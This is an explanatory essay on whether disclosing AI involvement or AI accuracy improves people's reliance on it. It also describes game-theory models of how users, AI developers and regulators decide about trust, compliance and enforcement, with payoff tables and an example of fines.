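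Participants in these experiments were told the source of a decision or a piece of work, but not how good it was. A bank could put the notice "AI assessed this application" on decisions from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time or from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Customers who know nothing else have to respond to both in the same way, so the notice can raise or lower trust but cannot help anyone choose between the models. Disclosing the source does not necessarily protect people from bad advice either. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that people followed AI advice to be dishonest about as often whether or not they knew where it came from.

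Disclosing performance gives people a reason to treat good and bad systems differently. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts and tried to identify who was telling the truth, with help from an AI that was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. Some learned its accuracy before giving their final answers. Without this information, people with a poor AI did worse than they would have done alone, but disclosing its accuracy removed the harm. A good AI helped whether or not participants knew its accuracy. Unlike the label experiments, this one varied the system's real quality, so it could show that disclosure made people's reliance better match that quality.

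Loan officers need to know a model's accuracy for particular groups, such as people who have just changed jobs, as well as its average accuracy. They also need to know how often they would be right themselves, because a model with 60 per cent accuracy is still useful if officers are right only 50 per cent of the time.

There is good reason to disclose AI involvement even if disclosure does not improve calibration, because an applicant who does not know that a model scored them cannot object to its use or ask for a human review. A bank should disclose both the model's involvement, so that applicants can use these rights, and its accuracy, so that officers can judge its advice.

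### A game between users, developers and regulators

Certificates and disclosures are of little use if nobody has a reason to check them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game in which a user decides whether to trust and use an AI system, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better rather than calculate the best strategy.

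The table shows the payoffs when the user trusts the system. The figures come from the paper's simulations, except for the user's loss of 2 from unsafe AI, which is assumed.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
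| Cuts corners | Does not enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Complying costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for cutting corners is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes someone. If the user does not trust the system, all three earn nothing, but the developer and regulator still bear any compliance or enforcement costs.

The regulator receives 4 whenever people use AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by not enforcing them. Other regulators copy this, developers then save 0.5 by cutting corners, and users leave. A larger penalty does not help, because nobody imposes it. (If even unsafe AI were better for users than no AI, they would keep using it.)

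One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 5 when the developer is unsafe, but only 3.5 when the developer complies, because there is nobody to catch. A regulator that doesn't enforce them earns 4 either way. If everyone uses AI, enforcing earns more on average only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once compliance becomes common, regulators enforce less, more developers become unsafe again, and the cycle repeats.

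In Alalawi and colleagues' model, trust lasts longer if users trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does not enforce the rules then loses its users and earns 0, while a regulator that enforces them earns 3.5 even if every developer complies. This works only if users can tell good regulators from bad ones, the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, and enforcement is affordable. When the cost of enforcement was raised to 5, more than the regulator could earn, regulators had no reason to enforce. Users who insisted on good regulation then also gave up low-risk AI that would have benefited them.

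The same reasoning applies to real fines. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. If a first violation had a 50 per cent chance of leading to the full fine, the expected fine would be $500,000. A company that could save more than this by breaking the rules would need another reason to obey, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits.

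Later models relax some of the assumptions. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, because users need some way to learn how developers and regulators behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models act as users, developers and regulators, but the results are not evidence of what people would do.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. Suppose somebody uses a chatbot 100 times, checks the first five answers and, finding them sound, checks one in ten of the rest. They make an average of 14.5 checks instead of 100. In the model, AI becomes both safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of making it safe and checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. If users stop checking altogether, unsafe systems can spread. Performance reports that are easy to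 obtain and understand would therefore help users and give developers a reason to make their systems safe.

In this model, however, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. It leaves out developers who behave well until users stop checking and then cut corners, which is where occasional checks would matter most.

Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out competition between AI companies, users' choice between systems, and companies' ability to move to places with weaker rules. Nobody has tested its predictions against real regulators, many of which receive public funding regardless of how many people use AI. The model also treats trusting a system and using it as the same decision, although many people use AI they do not trust.

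The model also omits affected people. Its users can punish a lax regulator by refusing to use AI, but a loan applicant cannot refuse the AI that a bank has chosen. If the bank profits from a system that wrongly refuses people who have just changed jobs, the bank has no reason to stop using it, and the regulator loses nothing by allowing it. Applicants would need some other way to put pressure on the regulator, such as complaints it has to answer or courts that can overrule it.
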